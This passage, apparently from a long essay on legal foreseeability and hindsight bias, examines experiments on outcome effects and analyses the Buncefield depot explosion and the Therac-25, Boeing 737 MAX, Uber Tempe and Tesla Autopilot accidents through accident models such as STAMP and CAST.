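Other methods are meant to help people who already know the outcome. In *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, Kneer and Skoczen tested three of them in ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In their main story, a farmer refurbishes the kitchens in the workers' lodgings instead of paying for flood protection. In one version nothing happens, and in the other a flood kills a worker and two children. The table shows how much the bad outcome raised ratings of negligence and blame, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

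| Remedy | Negligence, without and with the remedy | Blame, without and with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants rate the risk before they learn the ending | 0.61, 0.46 | 0.70, 0.56 |
| Participants read both possible endings, then learn which one happened | 0.60, 0.12 | 0.94, 0.48 |
| An expert witness puts the chance of a flood at 5 percent | 0.61, 0.28 | 0.70, 0.38 |

Rating the risk beforehand made no statistically significant difference. Seeing both endings worked much better. A similar instruction had failed in Duluth, probably because the judge only asked people to imagine alternatives, whereas Kneer and Skoczen supplied one. Earlier studies that reduced hindsight bias made participants give reasons why things might have gone differently. An inquiry could therefore require each member to use the same records to write an account of how the day might have ended safely.

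Kneer and Skoczen favour using an expert's probability estimate, which made the outcome's effects on perceived risk and negligence no longer significant. This would probably work less well in a real trial, where each side would bring an expert with a different estimate and both experts would know about the flood. An estimate made before the accident would be more trustworthy.

Relying on records made at the time also avoids errors in people's memories of their own predictions. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events during President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When participants later recalled their estimates, they overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. A witness who says "I always knew that drum was dangerous" may be sincere and wrong, so a dated email is better evidence. Investigators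 can still pick out the alarming records, which is why Dekker's method reconstructs the whole situation as people saw it.

Comparing the site with similar sites that had no accident addresses this selection problem. If ten similar refineries had the same maintenance backlog and memos expressing the same level of concern, the backlog and memos do not explain why only one exploded, and they would have been poor predictors of where an explosion would happen. The argument for this remedy is statistical, and Gordon classes it as a way of correcting a biased judgment rather than preventing one. The comparison does not show that the refinery was safe, because all ten may have been dangerous and the other nine may have avoided an explosion by luck.

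Courts can split a trial into stages, commonly deciding liability before damages. This can keep some details of the injuries from jurors while they consider whether the defendant was careless. Kamin and Rachlinski cite two studies suggesting that splitting trials may reduce the liability juries assign. Jurors still know that an accident happened. Wexler and Schopp, writing about psychiatric malpractice, proposed hiding even that, but Kamin and Rachlinski knew of no precedent for it and expected enormous practical difficulties.

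*How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias* (Bigus and Georgiou, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which auditors take excessive care when they expect biased judgments. In the model, lowering the standard of care to gross negligence generally does not solve this problem efficiently.

### When an accident is real evidence

Some apparent hindsight bias is ordinary learning. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, argues that courts should consider outcomes more often than they do. If a toaster explodes, the explosion is evidence that the toaster was dangerous. Bad decisions also end badly more often than good ones. In the essay's example, 25 of 100 good decisions end badly, as do 75 of 100 bad ones. Someone who knows only that one of these decisions ended badly should raise the probability that it was a bad decision from 50 to 75 percent.

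The same reasoning could explain part of the Duluth result. Before learning of the flood, a juror might think the annual risk was equally likely to be 5 or 15 percent, which averages 10. A flood in the first winter is three times as likely at the higher risk, so the juror should now give the 15 percent figure a probability of 75 percent. That raises the average estimate to 12.5 percent, above the legal threshold. The juror has reasoned correctly about the river but would be wrong to find the city liable on that basis, because the judge asked for the risk as it appeared when the city made its decision.

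An accident can give an investigator good reason to revise an estimate of how dangerous a plant was, and a safety agency should use the new estimate in its recommendations. Hindsight bias begins when the investigator assumes that people could have made the same estimate before the accident.

Outcomes can also help settle disputes about what someone knew. If a police officer claims to have smelled burnt marijuana before searching a car, finding some there makes the claim more believable. According to *Hindsight Evidence*, outcomes are most useful when better evidence is missing, and they can give a defendant who holds that evidence a reason to produce it. Investigators at Texas City had years of control-system data, so the explosion adds very little to what those records show about the operators' knowledge.

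The outcome of a decision does not change how much risk was acceptable. The essay gives the example of a father who looks after his children's money and bets half of it on black at roulette. The odds are known, so the bet was equally imprudent whether he won or lost.

Most people seem to regard the influence of the outcome on judgments of negligence as a mistake. When Kneer and Skoczen showed people both versions of the flood story side by side, about four in five rated the two farmers equally negligent. However, Kneer found in separate experiments that the everyday meaning of "reasonable" depends partly on how things turn out. Jurors may therefore apply the everyday meaning instead of the legal test, and a judge who says only "reasonable care" has not explained the difference.

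## Tracing an industrial accident to its causes

Early on Sunday 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hemel Hempstead, north of London, and formed a cloud of vapour that exploded. The blast injured 43 people, and the fire spread to more than 20 fuel tanks and burned for five days. Nobody died, but about 16,500 people worked on the industrial estate next door, and many of them would have been there on a weekday. The tank's gauge had stuck, and a separate switch that should have stopped the flow did not work.

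Whether this accident was foreseeable depends partly on what investigators count as its cause. Hardly anyone at the depot could have foreseen it if the cause was a missing padlock on the switch, but managers had had evidence since 2003 of another possible cause, the lack of a reliable way to stop a tank from overfilling. An investigator's accident model, or set of assumptions about how accidents happen, influences which of these causes they identify.

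### Four accident models

The oldest approach treats an accident as a chain of events, each causing the next, like Herbert Heinrich's row of falling dominoes. The investigator works backwards from the harm and stops at a "root cause". *A Review of Accident Modelling Approaches for Complex Critical Sociotechnical Systems* (Qureshi, 2008) says this works well for accidents caused by broken parts or human errors in relatively simple systems.

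The method has no rule for where to stop tracing causes. *The complexity of failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) discusses an airliner that took off from a closed runway at Taipei. One cause was a burnt-out taxiway light, but the paper traces the accident back to the Chinese civil war, which led to Taiwan's exclusion from the United Nations and so from international airport rules. In practice, investigators often stop at a person. The paper cites an analysis which found that investigators attributed 96 percent of the US aviation accidents they examined between 1999 and 2006 largely to the flight crew. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* calls the appeal of a single cause "root cause seduction" and warns that it leads organisations to fix symptoms and have the same accident again.

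The psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes line up. The holes can be mistakes made on the day or latent conditions, such as a poor design or too few staff, which may exist for years without causing harm. An investigator using this model asks how long each defence had been weak, and why. Dekker and colleagues object that this static picture cannot show how safety wore away over time.

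In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow focused on two properties of the system itself. Interactive complexity means that failures in apparently unrelated parts can combine in ways that nobody planned for and operators cannot understand at the time. Tight coupling means that steps follow one another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can intervene before the trouble spreads. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident however well people run it. He called such accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

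The engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), set out in *Engineering a Safer World*, starts from constraints such as "never pump petrol into a full tank". A hierarchy of controllers, from automatic devices and operators up to managers and regulators, has to enforce them. Each controller sends instructions down, gets feedback from below and relies on a process model, which is its picture of the current state of whatever it controls. An accident happens when the instructions are wrong, the feedback is missing or the picture is false. The *STPA Handbook* points out that components can interact unsafely even when none of them has failed, which is especially important for software.

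Applied to Buncefield, the four models lead to different questions about foreseeability.

| Model | What the investigator looks for | What someone would have had to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of events | The event that set off the others | That a loose lever would disable the switch on a night when the gauge stuck |
| Layers of defence | Long-standing weaknesses in each safeguard | That two unreliable safeguards would at some point fail together |
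| Normal accidents | Unplanned interactions and a lack of slack | That something unexpected would eventually defeat the safeguards |
| STAMP | Missing feedback, false beliefs and unclear responsibility | That supervisors could not reliably tell when a tank was full |

### Buncefield as a chain of events

The High Court judge Steel (2009) gives the fullest public account of the night in *Colour Quest Ltd & Ors v Total Downstream UK Plc & Ors*, a case about who should pay for the damage. The tank stood on the depot's western site, which belonged to Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd (HOSL), a joint venture owned 60 percent by Total and 40 percent by Chevron.

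- **6:50 p.m.** Petrol begins to flow from a pipeline into Tank 912. The delivery is 8,400 cubic metres and the tank has room for 4,971, so someone will have to switch the flow to another tank during the night.
- **Shortly after 3 a.m.** The gauge sticks at 96 percent full.
- **About 3:30 a.m.** The petrol passes the levels of two alarms. Both depend on the gauge, so neither sounds.
- **Before 5:20 a.m.** The petrol reaches the independent switch, which should close the valves. Nobody has padlocked its lever in place since a recent test, and the switch does nothing.
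- **About 5:20 a.m.** The tank overflows. The falling petrol breaks into droplets and evaporates into the cold, still air.
- **5:53 a.m.** Pipeline controllers at another site raise the flow by more than 60 percent without telling the depot.
- **6:01 a.m.** The cloud explodes, probably because of a spark from a fire pump that started when someone raised the alarm.

One candidate for the root cause is the padlock. *Buncefield*, a 2011 report by the Competent Authority, Britain's regulators of major hazards, explains that the padlock stopped the switch's lever from dropping below horizontal. Testers raised the lever to check the alarm and then returned it to horizontal. The lower position was meant for tanks that needed a warning of low levels. On Tank 912 it had no use and disabled the switch. After the accident the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, added a pin that did the same job as the padlock.

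Another possible cause is the pipeline supervisor's failure to notice for more than two hours that the reading had stopped rising. Total argued in the High Court that the supervisor knew the job perfectly well and that "his mind was not on the job". Chevron replied that Total's head office had never made sure the depot had proper procedures for filling tanks. The two companies were disagreeing about how far back to trace the causes. Steel accepted Chevron's argument and found that the lack of an adequate system for preventing overfilling was one of the causes.

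The chain is still useful because it shows that there was plenty of time to catch the fault, which is relevant to whether ordinary care would have prevented the accident. Booth, a safety professor whom Total engaged as an expert in the criminal case, recommends charting an accident in linear stages because the result is easier to understand and helps limit bias. The chain becomes misleading when an investigator treats the last link as the explanation.

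### Buncefield through CAST

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the investigation method built on STAMP. Leveson's *CAST Handbook* (2019) divides it into five steps.

1. Assemble the basic information. Define the loss, the hazard and the constraints that should have prevented it. Describe the events without blaming anyone, examine the physical equipment and write down the questions that arise.
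2. Draw the safety control structure, showing who was supposed to control what and what feedback they received.
3. Take each controller in turn. Establish its responsibilities, how it contributed to the loss, and why the people involved thought their actions were reasonable.
4. Examine the structure as a whole, including communication, coordination, safety culture and changes over time.
5. Recommend improvements, make someone responsible for each one and check later whether it worked.

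At Buncefield, the hazard was petrol outside its tank. Two constraints should have controlled it. The flow of petrol into a tank had to stop before the tank was full, and any spill had to stay inside the bund, the wall around the tanks.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes called in Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that maintained it. Nobody found out why it kept sticking. Staff did not record the failures in the electronic defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened.

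The gauge and the switch were meant to back each other up, but people relied on each to make up for the other. Suppose each device fails in one filling out of 100. If the failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000 fillings, but if the switch is permanently disabled, the tank will overflow once in 100 fillings unless a person notices. According to the Competent Authority, management never examined how unreliable the two devices were in combination.

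The control structure had gaps at nearly every level. Supervisors controlled only one of the three pipelines that supplied the depot. They could not see the flow rate in the other two, and to stop one in an emergency they had to telephone another terminal, use a call point on a neighbouring site or rely on the independent switch. HOSL had a board of directors but no employees, and Total's staff ran the site. Steel held Total responsible for the supervisor's negligence. But in the criminal case, *Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd v Regina*, the Court of Appeal ruled that a company without day-to-day control could still be the legal "operator" if it had notified the authorities that it was the operator. HOSL was later convicted. An investigator who diagrammed this structure before the accident would have seen that it was unclear who was in charge.

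In the control room, supervisors could view only one tank fully at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four. The red emergency stop button on the screen had never worked. Supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes for 84 hours in a week, and had brought in a small alarm clock to keep track of deliveries. More than 20 percent of fillings set off a high-level alarm, so supervisors had come to treat it as a routine signal to change tanks and did not worry when it stayed silent. The American Petroleum Institute's standard warned against using high-level detectors to control routine filling.

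After a poor handover between shifts, the supervisor also probably believed that a different, slower pipeline was filling Tank 912. When a colleague reported that a tank seemed to have split, he diverted the slower pipeline, and the overflow continued.

The contractors each had different parts of the information they needed. TAV knew that customers used its switches at hazardous sites but did not make clear that the padlock was essential. Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and Booth says they left the padlocks in the control room. HOSL and Total had no formal contract with Motherwell that set out what safety-critical work required. When new switches arrived in 2004, nobody carried out the formal review of changes that the depot's own safety report called for.

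Managers had their best warning in August 2003, when the gauge on Tank 903 stuck and the petrol rose about four metres above the reading. The independent switch worked that time. The terminal manager told supervisors that the incident could have led to a "major accident", and a colleague sent a report to head office, which did not respond. A gauge stuck again in November. HOSL's board heard about neither incident at its next recorded meeting. Steel thought Chevron was justified in calling the August incident a dress rehearsal for 2005. The same two supervisors were on duty both times.

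The legally required safety report was another missed opportunity. The version filed in July 2003 stated that every critical task had a written practice or procedure. But nobody had done the risk analysis that would have identified tank filling as critical, and no adequate procedure for it existed. A contractor had prepared the report, and HOSL's board never scrutinised it. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, was also part of the control structure. Participants in a European exercise noted that it had still not finished assessing the report more than two years after filing (JRC, *Highlights of our Buncefield Discussion*, 2018).

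Changes across the whole structure over time also help explain the accident. The amount of fuel passing through the depot had quadrupled since the late 1960s, and much of the increase came after a neighbouring terminal closed in 2002. Tanks had less spare room, supervisors had more to do, and the control room's equipment and procedures had not kept up.

These findings support recommendations beyond fitting a new padlock. Later versions of the gauging system could sound an alarm when a tank was filling but its reading did not change, which would probably have prevented the overflow. Managers also needed a fault log that someone senior read, and a way to plan deliveries from all three pipelines.

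CAST is limited as evidence of foreseeability because an investigator who examines every level of an organisation after an accident will nearly always find something wrong at each one. Comparable depots may also have had the same faults. The most useful findings for a court are those that someone could have acted on beforehand, such as the near miss of August 2003. CAST also does not determine who was legally at fault, because a person can contribute to an accident while behaving reasonably.

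### The dispute over the hazard and the size of the blast

British regulations on major accident hazards required operators to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents. According to Booth, the oil companies and the regulator believed the worst result of an overflow was a fire contained within the bund, which they did not regard as a major accident hazard. The depot therefore had no full numerical assessment of the risk of an overflow, and its training on major accidents did not cover overflows. Booth considers this confusion about the hazard an important root cause of the overflow, and cites the official investigation board's statement that people had not considered a major explosion "realistically credible".

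Booth discloses having worked for Total and also mentions evidence on the other side. The Health and Safety Executive's own guidance apparently did count an overflow as a major accident hazard, even if a bund fire was the worst anyone expected. The depot's safety report used Tank 912 for its major accident scenario because a fire there could spread to neighbouring tanks and a ruptured tank could send petrol into nearby lanes. The passage Steel quotes does not mention overfilling, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears. The terminal manager's 2003 message is stronger evidence because it used the words "major accident" about a tank that had nearly overflowed. Booth's argument may explain why nobody prepared for a huge explosion, but it does not explain why Total tolerated gauges that kept sticking.

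The size of the blast surprised specialists. According to *The Buncefield Explosion* (2011), a conference paper, common assessment methods would have predicted a pressure of 5 kilopascals, but the actual pressure was about 200. The Competent Authority concluded that the explosion was far more severe than anyone could reasonably have anticipated.

Total tried to use this in the civil case. It admitted that either it or HOSL was liable for the supervisor's negligence, but at first disputed that much of the damage was foreseeable. By the trial it argued only that nobody could have foreseen blast damage to buildings more than 451 metres from a point near the tank. Steel called this "rather remarkable", and Total abandoned it very early in the trial, so the High Court never had to decide whether a blast of that size was foreseeable.

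The criminal convictions did not settle the question either. Total pleaded guilty to failing to ensure the safety of its employees and other people so far as was reasonably practicable, and HOSL was found guilty of failing to take the measures necessary to prevent major accidents. The prosecution argued that Total should have foreseen a major explosion, according to Booth, but these offences concern the failure to control a risk and do not require proof that anyone could have predicted the size of the blast. The sentencing judge blamed "slackness, inefficiency and a more-or-less complacent approach to matters of safety". The judge also said, as quoted by The Independent, that an explosion on a working day might have killed "tens or even hundreds", but that describes how bad the accident could have been, not what Total should have expected.

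### Whether some accidents are unavoidable

Buncefield is a poor case for the defence that Perrow's theory seems to offer companies, namely that nobody can fairly blame them for an accident if their system is bound to have accidents. Perrow distinguished system accidents, which come from unexpected interactions, from accidents in which components fail in a sequence that people could anticipate. The overflow mostly belongs in the second group, because gauges had stuck and the switch had been out of order before, and supervisors had more than two hours to notice the problem. The behaviour of the vapour cloud, however, was a surprise.

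The defence is weak even for a system that fits the theory. If 100 plants each have a 1 percent chance of a serious accident in a year, the industry should expect about one a year, but the plant where it happens may still have been able to prevent it.

A company that accepts Perrow's view that its safeguards may fail in ways it cannot predict has a reason to limit the damage by storing less, keeping people further away and maintaining whatever will contain a spill. At Buncefield the joints in several bund walls were not fire-resistant, staff had seen some of them leak, and the risk assessments never considered a fire in more than one tank. Nobody needed to know how petrol would escape to see that the bunds had to hold it. Perrow went further and argued that society should abandon nuclear power because the possible harm was too great.

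The theory is therefore more a reason to impose obligations on companies than to excuse them. It is a better excuse for the operators on shift, who did not design the system and may have only minutes to understand it. However, a general duty to "expect surprises" would be too vague for a court to apply, so a claimant still has to identify a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken, such as repairing a leaking bund.

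Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, challenged Perrow's pessimism. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run complex and tightly coupled systems with few serious accidents. They attributed this record to constant training, backup from both colleagues and machines, and a willingness to let the person closest to a problem act on it. On a carrier, even a junior member of the deck crew can stop flight operations. Such an organisation would have treated the near miss of August 2003 as an emergency.

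A good safety record is weaker evidence against Perrow's theory than it looks, because a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year has about a 95 percent chance of getting through 50 years without one. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, and found enough close calls to favour Perrow's. Still, the high-reliability research is useful to a court because it shows what careful organisations do, which makes it harder for a company to argue that nobody could have managed the risk better.

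Dekker and colleagues criticise foreseeability itself. They argue that negligence law inherits a "Newtonian" assumption that anyone who knows enough about a system's starting conditions can predict what it will do. In a complex system, people can estimate probabilities but cannot be certain of outcomes, and a small decision can have disproportionately large effects. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA had gradually come to treat damage from falling foam as a maintenance issue. This was one of tens of thousands of similar decisions, and Dekker and colleagues think it unfair to single out such a decision for punishment once the outcome is known.

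Their warning about hindsight is sound, but they overstate what the law demands, because negligence requires only that the risk was recognisable, not that anyone could predict the harm with certainty.

They also argue that a complex accident has no single true story and investigators should collect several accounts instead of looking for the correct one. That is good advice for a safety investigation, which can learn from the accounts of the supervisor, the contractor and head office without ranking them. It is less useful to a judge such as Steel, who heard two accounts of why Tank 912 overflowed and had to choose between them, although they shared some facts, such as the missing padlock.

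## Software accidents in which nothing broke

After a software accident, investigators often find no failed part, because the program did what its makers had written and would do the same again given the same inputs. At Buncefield, by contrast, investigators found a gauge that had stuck and a switch that had not worked.

Software does not wear out the way metal and seals do, so if a program surprises people after five years in service, the cause was almost certainly there on the first day. Somebody made a design error by leaving out a requirement, making a wrong assumption about the world, or overlooking an interaction between parts that each worked properly. Leveson and Turner (1993) write in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that most computer-related accidents have come from errors in the requirements rather than in the code.

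A software maker therefore can't easily argue that the product was sound when it left the factory. A long record of safe use is also weaker evidence than it would be for a pump, because the program may not yet have received the combination of inputs that triggers the error. A backup computer running the same program doesn't help much either, because given the same inputs it will produce the same error at the same time.

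Reasonable care would not necessarily have found a flaw that was there from the start. A program with 50 on/off settings has about 1.1 quadrillion possible states, and testing a thousand of them every second would take more than 35,000 years. To prove constructive knowledge, a claimant usually needs a better argument than "they should have tested it more", such as evidence that engineers doing a competent hazard analysis would have asked the right question. Programs that engineers train on data, including AI agents, don't wear out either, but they are a harder case because nobody wrote down each behaviour.

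### The Therac-25 overdoses

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Leveson and Turner describe how the machine gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries.

The machine could treat a patient with a weak beam of electrons or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target. A turntable moved the target into place. If the strong beam came on when the target was not in place, the beam hit the patient directly.

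At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program could miss a change that the operator finished within that time. The machine fired the wrong beam, stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". Minor faults were so common that operators were used to pressing a key to continue. The operator pressed it, and the patient received a second overdose. After another patient suffered the same accident in April, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault, which appeared only when someone typed fast.

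The last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, came from a different error. The program skipped a check of the turntable's position whenever a counter read zero. The counter went up by one on every pass but could hold only 256 values, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong position. Someone who tested for this 100 times, at random moments, would have had about a two in three chance of missing the error. A reviewer who read the code and asked whether the program could ever skip the check would have been much more likely to find it.

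AECL had assumed that software could replace hardware safety devices. Its earlier Therac-20 had interlocks, independent devices that physically stopped the beam from firing in a dangerous configuration. AECL left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on the program, parts of which it had reused from older machines. The Therac-20's program turned out to contain the Tyler error too, but the old software had kept a good record because the interlocks stopped the beam and the error only blew fuses.

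The company's first safety analysis left out the software, although the machine's safety depended almost entirely on it, according to Wilfrid Laurier University's *The Therac-25 Incidents*. The analysts noted that software "does not degrade due to wear". But that is a reason to look harder for errors, because an error stays in every copy until somebody removes it. They also put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without explaining where the figure came from.

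AECL received several warnings before Tyler. In June 1985 a patient in Marietta, Georgia, told staff that the machine had burned her, but AECL said an overdose was impossible. After the next accident, in Hamilton, Ontario, its engineers could not reproduce the fault. They blamed a small switch and claimed their changes had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. In February 1986 the company told the Yakima hospital, where an earlier patient had developed burns, that neither the machine nor an operator could have caused them. It added that it knew of no similar injuries, although it had investigated the Hamilton accident and the Marietta patient had already sued.

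Nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so information about how AECL developed the software is incomplete, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*. The US Food and Drug Administration declared the machine defective in May 1986, and AECL eventually added independent hardware protection. The lawsuits were settled, so no court decided whether the overdoses were foreseeable.

The danger of a full-strength beam with no target in its path was obvious from the Therac-25's basic design, and AECL's own engineers had guarded against it on the Therac-20. AECL could fairly have argued that nobody would predict a fault that depended on how fast someone typed. But a reasonable manufacturer could have seen that it needed something other than software to stop the beam, even without knowing how the software would fail.

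### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The accidents killed 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor showed that the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was much too high. A flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. MCAS was working as Boeing had specified. It was designed to push the nose down when the angle was too high, and it used only that sensor's reading.

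Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, which sat farther forward, tended to lift the nose in some extreme manoeuvres. The first version acted only when both the angle of attack and the force of the manoeuvre were high, and it could move the tail stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, dropped the force condition and allowed a movement of 2.5 degrees. These changes made MCAS about four times as powerful and left it dependent on one angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft carried two.

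Boeing's hazard assessment classed an unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS software in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Under the certification rules, a system with that rating could rely on a single sensor. The rating depended on pilots recognising and correcting the problem quickly, within about four seconds according to a later investigation by the US House transportation committee.

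The assessment also left out much of what the pilots would face. Boeing had tested the situation in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but the NTSB found that Boeing had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause the movement. In a real failure, the false reading also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so pilots had to find the cause among several alarms. They also had to correct the stabiliser repeatedly, because MCAS could act again five seconds after each correction. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times before losing control. Boeing had removed MCAS from the pilots' manual, so the crew did not know it existed.

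Boeing had internal warnings about MCAS. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer asked in an email whether the design was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS activated on the same aircraft. The crew that day survived by cutting power to the stabiliser motor, but their report left out important details.

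The second crash was much more foreseeable than the first. In December 2018 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA and Boeing let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and reminded pilots of an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The Ethiopian crew cut power to the stabiliser, as the procedure required, but at the aircraft's high speed they could not turn it back by hand.

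Boeing at first relied on that procedure in its defence. Its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, described MCAS as one link in a chain of events, and later told the Senate that the company had made mistakes. Indonesia's investigators also found that a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor and that the airline's mechanics had not checked it properly. They gave Boeing a partial defence by finding that its assumptions about pilots, though wrong, were consistent with industry guidelines. One test pilot's slow response did not prove the guidelines wrong, but it gave Boeing a reason to test the four-second assumption on ordinary airline pilots with all the alarms sounding.

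The criminal case against Boeing concerned what the company had told the FAA about MCAS. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a charge of conspiring to defraud the agency. In 2022 a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the MAX, of fraud. Prosecutors later revived the case against Boeing, then reached a new agreement with the company, and a federal judge dismissed the charge at their request in November 2025. Boeing also accepted liability to the families of those who died on the Ethiopian flight, leaving only the amount of damages to decide.

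### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but was looking at a phone. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

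- **5.6 seconds before impact.** The car's sensors detect Herzberg, and the program classes her as a vehicle.
- **5.2 to 2.7 seconds.** The program switches several times between "vehicle" and "other". Each time, it discards her earlier positions, so it cannot calculate that she is crossing the road.
- **2.6 seconds.** The program classes her as a bicycle.
- **1.2 seconds.** The program calculates that she is in the car's path. It then delays any braking for one second, as Uber's engineers had intended.
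- **0.2 seconds.** An alarm sounds and the car starts to slow down.

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when it first detected Herzberg, roughly 360 feet away. Hard braking from that speed stops a car in about 100 feet. The sensors had provided enough information to avoid the collision, but the program could not classify someone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crossing. That omission is hard to excuse, because most pedestrians killed on American roads are hit away from intersections.

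Uber used the one-second delay because the program often raised false alarms, and a car that brakes hard for no reason may cause a crash behind it. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Both decisions left the operator as the main protection. Yet about five months before the accident, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A camera recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

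Robbie Miller, an operations manager, emailed Uber's executives five days before Herzberg's death to warn that the test cars were having too many accidents and that some operators were performing badly. The email is good evidence that the executives had actual knowledge of a general danger, although Miller did not predict that a car would fail to recognise a pedestrian.

The NTSB named the failure of the car's operator, Vasquez, to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It traced Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture. The company's self-driving division had no safety plan and no manager in charge of safety. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's lack of oversight and the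 decision of the pedestrian, Herzberg, to cross outside a crosswalk.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. The defence blamed Uber's decisions for the crash, but in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber resumed testing in late 2018 with two operators in each car and Volvo's braking system switched on, and later removed the one-second delay. Those changes show that better precautions were available, but an investigator still has to ask whether Uber should have seen the need for them earlier.

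The outcome fits the ordinary rules of criminal law, since Vasquez had a clear duty and neglected it. It is much less useful as a guide to preventing the next accident, because another operator alone in the same car might also have stopped watching.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 mph and overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing nearby, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

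The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the parked Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out these facts in her pretrial *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Tesla said its emergency braking was meant for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one.

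The plaintiffs originally claimed that the car had a manufacturing defect, meaning that something went wrong in producing that particular car. Bloom rejected the claim because nothing suggested that the car's Autopilot differed from Tesla's intended design. The plaintiffs had argued that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects and asked her to leave the question open, but she saw no reason to relax the burden of proof for new technology. The ruling supports the view that software failures are design failures. If every car runs the same program, a complaint about the program is a complaint about the design, though a corrupted copy in one car could be a manufacturing defect.

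Bloom's approach also fits the argument in Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that courts can handle new technologies with existing general legal principles.

The design claim went to the jury. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored their attention better, and made the car brake or warn McGee about what it had detected. They relied on several earlier warnings.

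- After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattention. It sent the recommendations to six carmakers, and Tesla did not respond.
- Tesla's manual said that the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let drivers use it on county roads like this one.
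- In three months, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car withdrew Autopilot because he was not paying attention. He often pulled over, put the car in park, then back in drive, and switched Autopilot on again. On the final trip he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.
- In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself.

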